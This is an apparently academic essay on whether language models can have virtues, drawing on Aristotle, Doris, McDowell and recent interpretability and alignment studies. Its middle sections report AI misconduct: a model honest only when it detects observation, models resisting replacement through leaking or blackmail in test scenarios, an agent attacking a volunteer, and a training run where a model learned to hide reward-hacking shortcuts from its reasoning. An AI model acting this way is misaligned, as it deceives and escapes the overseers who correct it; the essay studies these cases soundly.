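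According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016), there were problems replicating the famous dime experiment, though many other studies of mood and helping found a similar pattern. In another famous experiment, participants heard a crash and a woman's screams from the next room. Of those who were alone, 70% tried to help, compared with 7% of those sitting with a stranger who did nothing. In 219 street videos of public aggression, at least one bystander intervened 91% of the time, but most bystanders did not, since there were about 16 per incident and fewer than four of them intervened.

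Some philosophers defend the participants by suggesting that another virtue, such as trust in the stranger's judgment, outweighed their compassion. In *Situationism and trait-eliciting situations*, Piovarchy (2023) argues that stress, ambiguity and unfamiliarity can temporarily prevent people from recognising moral reasons or acting on them, which is different from lacking the trait. These conditions work much like a mask on a disposition. The most common reply, though, is that virtue was always supposed to be rare. Aristotle thought that most people avoid wrongdoing because they fear the penalties, so the callers' behaviour would hardly have surprised him.

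That last reply seems right about what virtue is, but it makes machine virtue harder to defend. If few people are virtuous, behaving as consistently as an average person is not enough to show that a network has a virtue. Still, situationism removes one bad argument against machine virtue, since a critic can't dismiss a network for being swayed by trivial details while assuming that people are not.

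Doris's opponents sometimes fall back on the view that virtue is mainly a way of seeing, so a person can have it and still act badly under pressure. He answers with an epitaph: "his ethical perceptions were unfailingly admirable, although he behaved only averagely". His point, that perceiving well is not enough for virtue, would also apply to a network that only classifies cases.

Networks are in one respect easier to study than Isen and Levin's callers, because a tester can restart a network and change a single detail, while no caller could be put in both situations with no memory of the first. Researchers now measure patterns of behaviour in language models. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) treats a trait as a consistent pattern of behaviour. *Evaluating alignment of behavioral dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry, 2026) turns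 established psychological assessments into large sets of situational tests.

### What a score of 95% can hide

Suppose that the car dealer's network is honest 99% of the time when its input contains signs that somebody is checking, and 40% of the time when it doesn't. A tester runs 1,000 conversations, and 93% of them contain such signs:

| | Conversations | Honest | Dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|
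| Observed | 930 | 921 | 9 |
| Unobserved | 70 | 28 | 42 |
| All | 1,000 | 949 | 51 |

The overall score is 0.93 × 0.99 + 0.07 × 0.40, or about 95%. A second network that is honest 95% of the time whether or not anyone is checking would get the same score. But if only a tenth of real customers' conversations contain signs of checking, the first network will be honest in 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.40, or about 46%, of them, while the second will still be honest in 95%.

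Doris's definition gives the right result if *p* is the probability in a given kind of situation, not an average over all situations. If the choice is between a true answer and a false one, random choice would give the true answer half the time, so the first network does worse than chance when nobody seems to be checking. It has a strong disposition to be honest under observation, which is the same local trait the fearful trader has.

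Doris also explains why the 70 unobserved conversations deserve more attention than the other 930. He calls a situation *diagnostic* if it is unfavourable enough to a behaviour that the behaviour, when it occurs, must be partly due to the agent. Telling the truth in front of an inspector shows little about the agent, because almost anyone would do it. The 70 unobserved conversations contain 42 of the 51 lies, so a tester who reported the two groups separately would see the problem at once. The tester can still watch the unobserved group, provided the input contains no signs of observation, because those signs are all the network can respond to.

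### Fixed outputs

These percentages fit the idea that a disposition is a tendency. Stenseke describes dispositions as "probabilistic tendencies", but also writes that a trained agent's policy gives "definite outputs" for particular inputs. If the network must always give the same answer to the same input, it may seem wrong to call this a tendency. Anjum and colleagues hold that a tendency never guarantees its outcome, because some further factor could always have prevented it. For example, a bomb in a busy square tends to kill people, even though a bird might peck the fuse loose before it explodes.

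A machine with a fixed policy still passes this test. The mathematical function guarantees an output for each input, but the machine that computes it can lose power, its camera can fog up, or its motor can jam on the way to the water. So the robot still only tends to go in when somebody is drowning. Somebody drowning can also produce countless different camera images, and a network with fixed outputs might send the robot in for 97 out of 100 of them.

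Adding randomness would not make the trait more of a virtue. A network that tells the truth with probability 0.95 and otherwise lies at random is less honest than one that always tells the truth. Doris notes that for Aristotle a good person will *never* do hateful and mean acts, which sounds much more like a fixed policy than a random choice.

Stenseke has a different concern about fixed systems. He writes that if every part of an agent were static, it could not learn from experience and would apply the same rule-following procedures to every situation. He is right that such an agent could not learn, but it would not necessarily follow rules. Freezing a network's weights does not put an instruction into it, and the frozen network can still respond differently to different situations.

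### Objects, habits and skills

Kasirzadeh and McGeer think this ability to improve distinguishes some kinds of disposition from others. They build on the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who held in 1949 that intelligence consists of dispositions, but of a different kind from the fragility of glass. Glass is fragile without any practice, whereas people and animals acquire their abilities by trying something and adjusting it in response to feedback. They lose those abilities if they stop practicing, as when a dog whose master disappears eventually stops sitting on command.

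Abilities range from habits to skills. Reciting the alphabet is a habit, and each performance is a copy of the one before. Driving is a skill because a good driver can adjust to an unfamiliar car or to driving on the other side of the road, and learns from doing so. Ryle's examples of skills include mountaineering, constructing arguments and moral reasoning. Drilling is enough to produce a habit, but a skill requires training that develops the pupil's own judgment.

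A skill can show itself in an unlimited variety of ways, and no brain could already contain a response for every situation it might meet. Kasirzadeh and McGeer argue that it doesn't have to, because a skilled person's brain keeps changing as she practises. The robustness of her skill therefore exists across time rather than at any one moment.

They then place two kinds of AI system on this scale. Traditional rule-based programs have only the kind of disposition that objects have. A chess program of this kind that loses to a strategy will keep losing to it, because losing changes nothing inside the program. Systems that use reinforcement learning acquire abilities through feedback. Simple ones, which find their way through a maze or balance a pole, have something like habits, while advanced ones, which play Go or generate text, have something closer to skills.

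Kasirzadeh and McGeer call these abilities "blended" because they do not quite match the human kinds. A trained network keeps its ability without practice, and an engineer can copy it to another machine in one step. It does not get tired or distracted, but it may fail when conditions differ from its training in ways a person would hardly notice. A network with frozen weights is an especially strange mixture because it acquired its ability through training, as a pianist does, but the ability is now a fixed property, like the fragility of a glass.

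Kasirzadeh and McGeer accept that an exact physical duplicate of a skilled person would have her skills without practising, though they think the case is a misleading guide to living creatures, whose abilities fade. By the same reasoning, a copied network is as honest as the original. But the copy may lack a way to cope with situations that neither network has met. A network can cope by changing its weights, but it can also adjust to what has just happened by storing a trace of it, as Guarini's context units did.

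BridgeWorld's agents have habits at most, because the courage they learned from feedback produces only one kind of response to one kind of emergency. A virtue would need to be more like a skill, which can keep developing. This seems to conflict with Aristotle's demand for a firm and unchangeable character, but the two are compatible if a person's commitment stays fixed while her skill in acting on it grows. An honest doctor does not reconsider whether to deceive her patients each time it would be convenient, but she can spend decades learning how to tell them bad news.

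For Ryle, a skilled person also partly understands what makes a performance go well or badly, and can treat that as a reason to act differently. Kasirzadeh and McGeer leave open whether any reinforcement learner does this. A game-playing system can change its strategy after a defeat just because the new one earns more reward, without grasping why it is better. Kasirzadeh and McGeer suspect that the difference is a matter of degree, and that a system that responded to its surroundings in complex enough ways would have to represent the reasons for its actions.

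## Whether language models have stable character traits

BridgeWorld's agents learned very few kinds of response. A large language model has far more ways to show a character, since it can write an apology, refuse a request or talk somebody out of a bad loan. Its developers also train it to have a character.

Developers train language models in two stages. In the first, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, point out that this enables it to play many characters, since continuing a pirate's speech means predicting what a pirate would say. In the second stage, post-training, the model learns to play one character in particular, a helpful, honest and harmless "Assistant". Developers train it on examples of good conversations and reward it based on people's ratings of its answers.

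Many developers also write down the traits they want. OpenAI has its Model Spec, which covers honesty, style and conflicting instructions, as Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, explain. Anthropic has its constitution for Claude. One way to train on such a document is Constitutional AI, which Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, illustrate with a request for help in stealing a grandfather's wallet:

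1. A model trained only to be helpful gives advice on how to do it.
2. A second model, which has the constitution in front of it, criticises this answer and rewrites it as a refusal.
3. The trainers pair the original question with the rewritten answer, and fine-tune the model on many such pairs. (Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples.)

Suppose the used-car dealer now answers customers with a model trained this way, and its answers are honest. There are at least three possible explanations for this honesty. If it is a *trait* of the model, it will last through long conversations, odd requests and chances to profit from a lie. If it belongs to a *role*, it will last until a customer asks the model to play a ruthless salesman. If it is a *test habit*, the model will answer honestly when a question resembles an honesty test, but this won't carry over to selling cars. The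 line between a trait and a role is blurred, since a role that almost nothing could make the model drop would be practically the same as a trait.

### Rules that shape a disposition

A constitution, a written description of a model's intended character, complicates the contrast between rules and dispositions because the same sentence can work as a rule in one model and as a cause of dispositions in another. The test in the previous section was whether an engineer can change what a machine does by editing one line of its instructions. Some developers put the constitution in the *system prompt*, the text that a model receives at the start of every conversation. Changing "be honest" to "be flattering" there will change the next answer. But if the constitution was only used in training, editing it changes nothing until somebody trains the model again.

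Some cases fall in between. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, trained a model to be nonchalant and asked it to write its own biography. It listed "eight guiding principles" that restated the constitution used in its training. A model that can recite its principles might also rely on them while it writes.

Anthropic's earlier constitution was closer to a list of instructions, such as choosing the least racist or sexist response. According to Fortune (2026), the company now tries to teach the model *why* it should act in certain ways. Askell and colleagues explain that Anthropic keeps clear rules mainly for cases where errors would have severe consequences, where individual judgment may not be robust enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would encourage people to manipulate the model.

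Readers disagree about whether Anthropic's constitution for Claude is virtue ethics. A commentator at Lawfare compares it to a screenwriter's "character bible" and thinks its main concern is Claude's moral formation. *Does Anthropic's Constitution Really Capture Virtue Ethics?* disagrees because the training still starts from individual principles and evaluations of individual behaviour. But that objection would also apply to Aristotle, who thought that people become just by doing one just act after another. Starting from individual acts does not rule out ending with a character. Both readings are about the document, so they don't settle whether the model has the character it describes.

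The philosopher Jörg Noller offered a third reading in 2026. He accepts that models trained with a constitution show stable patterns of behaviour guided by norms, but denies that these patterns are virtues, because he thinks virtue requires a body, feeling and practical judgment. He uses the term "Artificial Moral Character" only as a tool for analysing how people build their own moral commitments into technical systems and stabilise them there. A speed bump, for example, puts a town's commitment to safe streets into effect at all hours without being careful itself.

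Noller's reading is useful for deciding who is responsible, since it focuses on the people who wrote the constitution and deployed the model. But the human origin of the commitments is a weak argument against machine virtue, because children also get their first commitments from other people. The case against machine virtue depends mainly on feeling and judgment, which later sections discuss. Noller's reading also depends on the empirical claim that the commitments are stable once they are in the model.

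### Directions inside a model

Lewis's definition of a disposition requires an intrinsic property that helps to cause the response. Researchers have found a candidate for the property underlying language models' traits. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes how a team extracted "persona vectors" for evil, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users to please them) and hallucination (making things up). For each trait, the team compared a model's internal activity when prompted to show the trait with its activity when prompted to suppress it.

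The arithmetic is simple. Imagine a layer with only three units. Their average activity is (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) when the model answers honestly and (0.3, 0.1, 1.2) when it answers dishonestly. Subtracting gives

*v* = (0.6, 0, −0.8)

which happens to have length 1. To measure how honest some new activity *h* is, multiply the matching entries and add them up. For *h* = (0.5, 0.7, 0.5), the score is 0.3 + 0 − 0.4 = −0.1, which is slightly on the dishonest side. *Steering* the model means adding a multiple of *v* while it runs:

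*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

With α = 0.5, *h*′ is (0.8, 0.7, 0.1) and the score rises to 0.4.

Steering provides evidence that a direction helps cause a behaviour, rather than only correlating with it. Adding the evil direction makes a model's answers malicious and subtracting it makes them better, so the direction plays some part in producing the behaviour. But steering strongly enough in any direction may also change what a model writes. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) therefore compares steering away from sycophancy with steering along ten random directions of the same strength.

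A model can have an honesty direction without having honesty as a trait. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data, and its score on MASK, an honesty benchmark, fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. They then steered it with an honesty direction extracted before the fine-tuning, and its score rose to 79.4% with one method and 74.6% with another. So the less honest model still had the honesty direction. The direction is like a scale, and a trait would be a tendency to stay at one end of it.

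The same trait can also work differently in different models. An audit of 53 traits, *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), found that an ordinary persona direction in one model can act as a safety-sensitive policy in another, where the standard method of comparing prompts does not recover it. The audit also cites a proof that steering results do not pick out a unique direction. These findings are a problem for anyone who treats a single vector as the model's honesty, but less so for a functionalist, because different states can realise the same role.

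*Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare 2026) concludes from persona vectors that a persona is a controllable parameter, whereas a character would be a commitment that maintains itself. But a trait can be controllable. Alcohol can make a cautious man reckless, and he was still cautious before he drank it. Zare's point about maintenance is stronger, because a cautious man tends to become cautious again when he sobers up and may avoid drinking next time, and steering experiments do not show that a model does anything similar.

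### Narrow lessons with broad effects

In 2025, researchers fine-tuned models to write code with security holes and then asked them about unrelated things. The models sometimes gave malicious answers, a result known as *emergent misalignment*. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), this happened in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. If a model had a separate habit for every kind of request, this training would have affected only the code it wrote.

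The control is the most interesting part of the experiment for a theory of virtue. When the researchers presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared. Writing the code betrayed an unsuspecting user in one case and helped a teacher in the other. So repeating an act affected the model's character differently depending on what kind of act it was in context.

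The follow-up study looked for the internal cause. It found a small set of directions, a "persona subspace", that was already in the model before fine-tuning and that four unrelated kinds of harmful training data had in common. Its researchers intervened in three ways:

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary narrow fine-tuning | 27.7% |
| Fine-tuning with the subspace removed from the model's activity | 0.0% |
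| Fine-tuning with the subspace removed from the weight updates | 26.6% |
| No fine-tuning, subspace added to the activity | up to 45.4% |

The second and fourth rows are good evidence that one internal state lies behind many kinds of bad behaviour. We would expect this of a trait but not of a lookup table. But since the subspace existed before the fine-tuning, the fine-tuning may have brought out a character that the model had learned to play from text. Fictional villains usually behave badly in more than one way, so playing such a character could also explain the range of bad behaviour. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activity on a question before the narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards.

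The misaligned character is also inconsistent. Even in the worst ordinary run in the table, more than 70% of the answers were fine. The benchmark in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately, because a single rate doesn't show what kind of misalignment a model has. It also pairs each harmful training set with a harmless one. The paper reports that the effect appears across model families and sizes, even when the fine-tuning changes very little, and that it is still not known why the effect is so broad.

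The financial model shows that a language model can be honest and still behave badly in other ways. Fine-tuning raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. Steering it towards honesty made it more honest than the original model, but it still gave misaligned answers more than 20% of the time.

These findings suggest that the models' internal states are broad but not firm. Good dispositions that training on careless code could undo would not satisfy Aristotle's third condition, that virtuous actions come from a firm and unchanging character. It would be unfair to require that no training could ever change a model, since years in bad company can also corrupt a person. But these models needed little training to change, and they showed no sign of resisting it.

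### Whether the character survives pressure

Changing a model's weights puts extreme pressure on its character traits. Customers can only send text, so the more practical question is how much prompting it takes to make the model stop showing those traits.

Maiya and colleagues built their training method partly to answer this. They gave each of three small models (4 to 8 billion weights) eleven characters, including sarcastic, loving, poetic and misaligned ones. For each character they wrote about ten first-person sentences, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease". A larger model generated answers to questions in character, and the team trained the small model to favor those answers over its own. The small model then generated 10,000 reflections on itself and 2,000 conversations with itself, and the team trained it on these too.

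To see what had changed, they told each model to choose one of two traits, such as pedantic or supportive, and adopt it. Another model judged which one it had adopted. From 25,000 such choices they ranked about 150 traits. The three models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the loving character, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The training also suppressed opposite traits that the constitution had never mentioned.

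Next they tried to break the characters. They added instructions such as "Ignore any notions of role-play" to 500 prompts, and a separate network guessed from each answer which of the eleven characters had written it. Models that had their character only from a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. The trained models kept theirs better on average than prompted or steered ones. In another test, the first answer in a conversation came from the original model, and the trained model had to continue. The guessing network's scores, on a scale where 1 is perfect, show how much the self-written material added:

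| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from the larger model only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| With reflections and self-conversations | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

This is the clearest evidence that training can produce something more stable than a role taken from a prompt, but the stable part may be mostly style. When asked where to buy steroids, the models trained to be sarcastic, poetic and protective all decline to help, each in its own style, and a network can guess the character from that style. Telling a model to stop role-playing also doesn't test whether it resists temptation. A better test of honesty would give the model a reason to lie and check whether what it says is true, regardless of tone.

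One result goes beyond style. The misaligned character's constitution describes a preference for advice that is plausible but subtly wrong, and the misaligned Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 67.4% to 53.9%, while the loving version scored 65.3%. The misaligned tendency seems to have spread from conversation to multiple-choice questions, though training on wrong answers may instead have damaged the model's knowledge.

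Lu and colleagues examined the default Assistant in three open models with 27 to 70 billion weights. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its average activity in each. The roles differed mainly in how much they resembled the Assistant, and this main difference was nearly the same in all three models. The researchers subtracted the average activity across roles from the default Assistant's activity to get a direction, the "Assistant Axis", along which they could track a model through a conversation.

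In conversations of up to 15 turns about coding or writing, the models stayed near the Assistant end of the axis. They drifted away when simulated users talked about emotional troubles or pressed them on their own nature. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that answer had moved from the previous one. A model's position therefore depended much more on the user's latest message than on its own previous position. A calm person can also be provoked, but her temperament tends to make her calm again, and these models have little tendency to return to an earlier state in this way.

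Drift makes bad behaviour more likely. Without a special prompt, the models gave harmful answers to 0.5% to 4.5% of harmful questions. When prompted to play a suitable character, such as an extremist, they did so for 65.3% to 88.5%. Not every departure is dangerous, however. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to their character. For these three models, the Assistant is closer to a role that they can drop than to a stable character.

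The researchers also found a way to keep models closer to typical Assistant behaviour. Whenever a model's score on the axis falls below a minimum τ, the program adds just enough of the axis to bring the score back up to τ. In the three-unit example, with τ = 0.2, activity that scores −0.1 gets 0.3*v* added to it, while activity that scores 0.4 stays as it is. This cut harmful answers to the role-playing prompts by nearly 60% without making the models less capable. On a functionalist view, it does not matter that engineers added the mechanism, since the whole system now has a steadier disposition. But the mechanism would also restrain the model in a situation that called for courage outside the range of typical Assistant behaviour.

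### Questionnaires and conduct

Language models give quite stable answers to personality questionnaires, but these answers are a poor guide to how most models behave. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) compared the answers with behaviour in five tasks. It reports that self-reported traits matched the expected behaviour at close to chance rates in small and medium-sized models, and only sporadically in the best models of the time. The main exception was the Qwen family, whose self-reported traits all lined up with one measure of honesty. Since a model can learn from text how agreeable people answer questionnaires without learning to be agreeable, a stable score for most models reflects only a habit of answering in a certain way.

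Del Pinal and colleagues got a more encouraging result by first changing the models' character, then measuring both what the models said and what they did. They trained models on three constitutions. The "Virtuous" one, based on Aristotle, emphasises excellence, honesty, justice, autonomy and self-worth. The "Subordinate" one, based on Aristotle's notorious account of natural slaves, emphasises obedience to human authority. The third is a generic list of principles about being helpful and harmless.

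The questionnaire had 779 items about matters such as gaining power or accepting oversight. Even when the training had covered only ordinary harms such as theft, the Virtuous models endorsed the riskier answer most often and the Subordinate models least often. The team then tested models as assistants in fictional organisations. In 50 scenarios, somebody pressed the model over several turns to give up a power such as acting without approval. In another 240, the model read in its inbox that the organisation planned to replace it or restrict its tools, and could accept, argue, leak information or use blackmail. The Virtuous models again resisted more than the Subordinate ones, so their behaviour had shifted in the same direction as their questionnaire answers.

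That pattern is hard to explain as a habit of answering tests a certain way, because the scenarios look nothing like a questionnaire. It is also unlikely to be just a matter of style. The models had acquired a tendency that also appeared in situations outside their training. However, nobody tried to talk them out of the character, so it could still be a role.

The tendency is not necessarily a virtue. The Virtuous models were safer than the Subordinate ones when users asked for help with weapons or crimes, since a model trained to obey will also obey bad people. But a constitution that praises autonomy and self-worth was likely to produce resistance to control, and one that gave more space to humility might not have. Anthropic says it wants Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent", so it matters which traits a model associates with "virtuous".

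Recent agents differ widely in how well their conduct matches their makers' standards. *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to*, a 2026 evaluation of 16 models, found that all of them did things that their makers' usage policies prohibit. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did so at a rate of 2% and xAI's Grok 4.3 at a rate of 79%, and nine of the models did so in most runs. No general claim about language models would fit both Claude and Grok. A rate of 2% under temptation is evidence of a fairly strong disposition to comply, at least in situations like those tested.

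Some of the improvement is recent. While training its Claude 4 models, Anthropic found that they could misbehave as agents, and it was at first unsure which remedies would work outside the scenarios where it had seen the misbehavior. It reports that changes to its safety training have substantially improved its models since Claude Opus 4.5. Failures still occur outside the laboratory. Anthropic's summer 2026 survey of such failures describes an agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code for a software project, trying to change his mind.

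### A penalty on written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so developers can inspect that reasoning as well as the models' conduct. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which the trainers meant to penalise the model for reward hacking, or taking shortcuts, but accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning too.

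The run was small and was not part of the training of Gemini 4 Argon or any other released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

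Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that 26% more signs of shortcuts means 26% more shortcuts. The number it mentioned in its reasoning then fell from 89 to about 80, while the number it didn't mention rose from 11 to about 46. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was becoming more honest in its work.

The run clearly did not produce a disposition to avoid shortcuts. It may have produced a disposition to hide them, like that of the fearful trader, who cares only about what an inspector can see. But the figures also fit a simpler description, that the model learned to leave certain words out of its reasoning. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the omission. The penalty may not have caused the extra shortcuts, because training on an imperfect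 reward can produce those by itself.

Asking the model afterwards whether it took a shortcut would help to distinguish a habit of wording from concealment. If it answers yes, the omission is a habit of wording. If it answers no, but answers yes to someone who already has proof, then its answers depend on whether the person asking can check them, and it is concealing the shortcut. Emergent misalignment is a good reason to run this test, because training a model to leave things out in one narrow setting could lead it to do so elsewhere.

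Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Argon itself did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests that Google designed to elicit sabotage, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

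## Whether virtue needs an understanding that training cannot supply

Socrates thought that virtue was a kind of knowledge. If he was right, a machine could respond well in every test and still lack virtue because it did not understand what it was responding to. Some philosophers think that no amount of training could give a machine this understanding.

Consider a tactful lie. Daniel has to speak at his brother's funeral. The evening before, he reads the speech to a friend and asks whether it is all right. It rambles, and it calls his niece Maria when her name is Marta. A good friend tells him, gently, because he can still fix it. In a second version of the story, the friend first hears the speech at the funeral, and Daniel asks her the same question an hour later, in tears. Many people would think she should say "It was lovely", even though she doesn't believe it. (Readers who think that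 every lie is wrong can substitute a kind remark that is true. The friend still has to decide whether to mention the mistakes.)

### What a kind person sees

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, describes kindness as a reliable sensitivity to what situations require. The friend comforts Daniel because she recognizes that the situation calls for it. A lioness defending her cubs isn't brave in the strict sense, since she acts from blind instinct. Someone who comforts Daniel to gain a good reputation isn't showing kindness either. But the friend doesn't need a theory of what she is doing, or even the concept of kindness, as long as she sees comforting him as "the thing to do".

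If she were sensitive only to Daniel's feelings, she would tell the lie on both days. On the evening before, she also has to see that Marta deserves to hear her own name at her father's funeral, which is more a matter of fairness. Any situation can mix such considerations, so McDowell concludes that nobody can fully possess one virtue without possessing them all.

McDowell also argues that no set of rules captures what she sees, a claim known as *uncodifiability*. The rule "Don't criticise what people can no longer change" gives the right answer on both days. But it could give the wrong one if Daniel had to give the speech again at a memorial on Sunday, or if he were a priest who speaks at funerals every week and wants to improve. The rule's author could add a clause for each case. McDowell thinks that however subtle the code became, applying it mechanically would still sometimes strike even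 its author as wrong.

The friend instead has a sense of which fact matters most. McDowell calls this the perception of *salience*, and he thinks the salient fact can silence other considerations instead of outweighing them. For the friend, Daniel's mistake is no reason at all to speak at that moment. A guest who longs to correct the name but stays quiet shows self-control, which Aristotle distinguished from virtue.

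A network can copy the structure of silencing. Take a hidden unit with two inputs between 0 and 1, one for how serious the mistake is and one for whether it is too late to fix it:

output = max(0, mistake − 2 × too late)

If the mistake has a value of 0.8, the unit outputs 0.8 on the evening before and 0 after the funeral, because 0.8 − 2 is negative. The mistake then contributes nothing through this unit, whatever weight the later layers give it. This likeness is only structural, and it doesn't show that the network sees the situation as the friend does.

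### Why both sides cite McDowell

*Artificial Moral Cognition* lists McDowell's article in its references. His view has an obvious appeal, because if virtue is a trained sensitivity and not a set of rules, engineers don't have to write the rules. His description of moral teaching also resembles machine learning. The teacher shows the pupil what to do in a few cases and talks a little about why, and the pupil then goes on to new ones.

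But McDowell thinks pupils manage this because people share a human nature and a way of life, including a sense of what is similar to what, what is funny and what is outrageous. He uses Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a man who learns to add 2 and continues the series correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004 and 1008. Nothing the man wrote earlier excluded this, so even a simple formula does not by itself make people go on in the same way.

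A network does not automatically share any of this. It could agree with people about every speech in its training data because it had learned to track something irrelevant, such as length, and then misjudge the next one. Language models are in a better position than Guarini's small networks because they learn from text by people who do share a way of life. That is some reason to expect them to judge new cases as people would, though we expect this of each other because we share that way of life ourselves.

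McDowell also imagines a man who correctly writes 1002 and 1004 but feels that sheer habit has taken over from his reason. Something is missing even though his answers are correct. McDowell therefore supports the idea that a learner can do without moral rules, but not the input–output version of machine virtue, on which the right responses would be enough.

### Groff and Symons's argument

The philosophers Ruth Groff and John Symons use uncodifiability against machine virtue. Groff and Symons, in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, start from Aristotle's distinction between natural virtue, which they understand as good habits of reaction and a wish to do right, and full virtue, which adds practical wisdom. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

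1. Full virtue requires practical wisdom, the power to tell what to do in any situation, even when good principles conflict.
2. No rule, and no generalisation from earlier cases, identifies the right act in every situation.
3. So nobody can turn practical wisdom into a program or a set of links from stimulus to response.
4. A machine learning system can act only on rules or on probabilities derived from its training examples.
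5. Therefore a machine learning system cannot have practical wisdom, or full virtue.

Groff and Symons grant for the sake of argument that a machine could be as good as a nice teenager. In one of their examples, a man has promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day, and then gets the chance to hear Primus, a band he has wanted to see all his life. A teenager may insist that a promise is a promise, but some adults would forgive the man for going. Groff and Symons doubt that a machine could judge whether the promise or the concert matters more.

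They have the same doubt about lies that spare someone's feelings. A wise person weighs Daniel's grief against the effects on trust, including long-term effects and effects on other people. A machine could learn honesty from one set of examples and kindness from another, but they ask whether it would then need a third set to learn which to apply, and whether that set would need ranking too. This regress arises only if honesty and kindness are separate modules and something else has to choose between them. A single network can learn from whole cases, as in the unit above. There, the weight of Daniel's mistake depends on whether he can still fix it, and nothing ranks one principle over another.

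Their evidence about actual systems is also old. They discuss Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind described in 2022, which learned 19 rules but could not decide which to follow when they conflicted. Current language models can discuss such a conflict at length and choose a side, and one might well suggest asking a neighbour to water the geraniums.

The fourth premise is the weakest, because the argument uses "generalisation" in two senses. A generalisation can be a statement, such as "White lies to grieving people do no harm", and wise people don't live by such statements. It can also be the process of learning from past cases and responding to a new one. Networks do this, but so do wise people, which is why Aristotle thought practical wisdom takes experience. If the second premise covers only statements, it does not exclude networks, but if it also covers the process, it excludes everyone,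 including wise people.

Groff and Symons have a stronger argument when they say that such systems tend towards conformism. If most people in the training data say "It's great" whenever a friend shows them a speech, a system that imitates them will say it to Daniel on the evening before the funeral. It will have the majority's habit, and Aristotle contrasts habit with wisdom. But this problem comes from imitation, and a designer could instead score the reply by how the funeral goes.

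### Whether the argument rules out brains

Groff and Symons's third premise is that no regular sequences, certain or merely probable, describe practical wisdom, apart from the uninformative one that a wise person reliably identifies the right act. This is stronger than the claim that nobody can write the rules down. If laws of nature govern neurons, then a wise person's brain activity is also part of a regular sequence, and the argument would show that she isn't wise.

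Groff and Symons reject the view that causation consists of regular sequences, and propose that things act as they do because of their *powers*. On their view, laws only describe how things with certain powers behave. Not all powers show up as regular behaviour, and practical wisdom is one that does not. So human beings can be wise after all, provided this metaphysics is true.

This rescue makes the case against machines harder to defend. Groff and Symons say that artifacts have powers too, so they need a separate reason to think that a trained network lacks this one. They could point out that engineers design chips to behave regularly, whereas nobody designed the brain that way. But it is unclear how irregularity would make anyone wiser. If Daniel's friend could just as easily have blurted out "You got her name wrong" in exactly the same situation and state of mind, she would be less wise.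 Groff and Symons would presumably reply that wise judgment is neither regular nor random, but they would then have to explain why a brain can produce such judgment and a network cannot.

They add that calling practical wisdom a disposition helps only if dispositions are more than links from stimulus to response. On the inner-role version, they are more than that, because the friend's answer also depends on what she believes and wants.

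### Skill and explanation

Howard and Muntean borrowed Julia Annas's comparison of virtue with practical skill, which seems to suit networks because they also improve with practice. But Annas's idea of a skill is demanding. According to a review of her book *Intelligent Virtue* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, a learner has to understand the reasons behind her teachers' actions before she can decide correctly in new situations. A good tennis player doesn't deliberate over each shot, but she can explain afterwards why she played it.

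Annas, quoted in MacIver (2021), contrasts this kind of learning with "the non-rational picking up of a knack". Annas's earlier article *Virtue as a skill* attributes the same demand for understanding to the ancient philosophers who first compared virtue to a skill. They were interested in skill because it involves grasping the principles of a field and being able to reflect on whether an action is justified.

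On this view, Muntean and Howard's agent has at most a knack, because it can't explain why it classifies an action as it does. It might correctly label the comforting lie "right" after the funeral and "wrong" the evening before, yet be unable to say what the difference was. Howard and Muntean would let it construct a rationalisation afterwards, but that is not an account of how it decided. The comparison with skill therefore counts against their own model.

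Language models can explain themselves fluently, but their explanations may be false. Suppose a model comforts Daniel by saying only "It was lovely" about his speech, and explains that he could no longer change it. A tester can run the conversation again, adding that Daniel will repeat the speech on Sunday. If the model gives the same answer, its explanation was false or at least incomplete. If its answers keep changing as its explanations predict, that is evidence that it has more than a skill at explaining.

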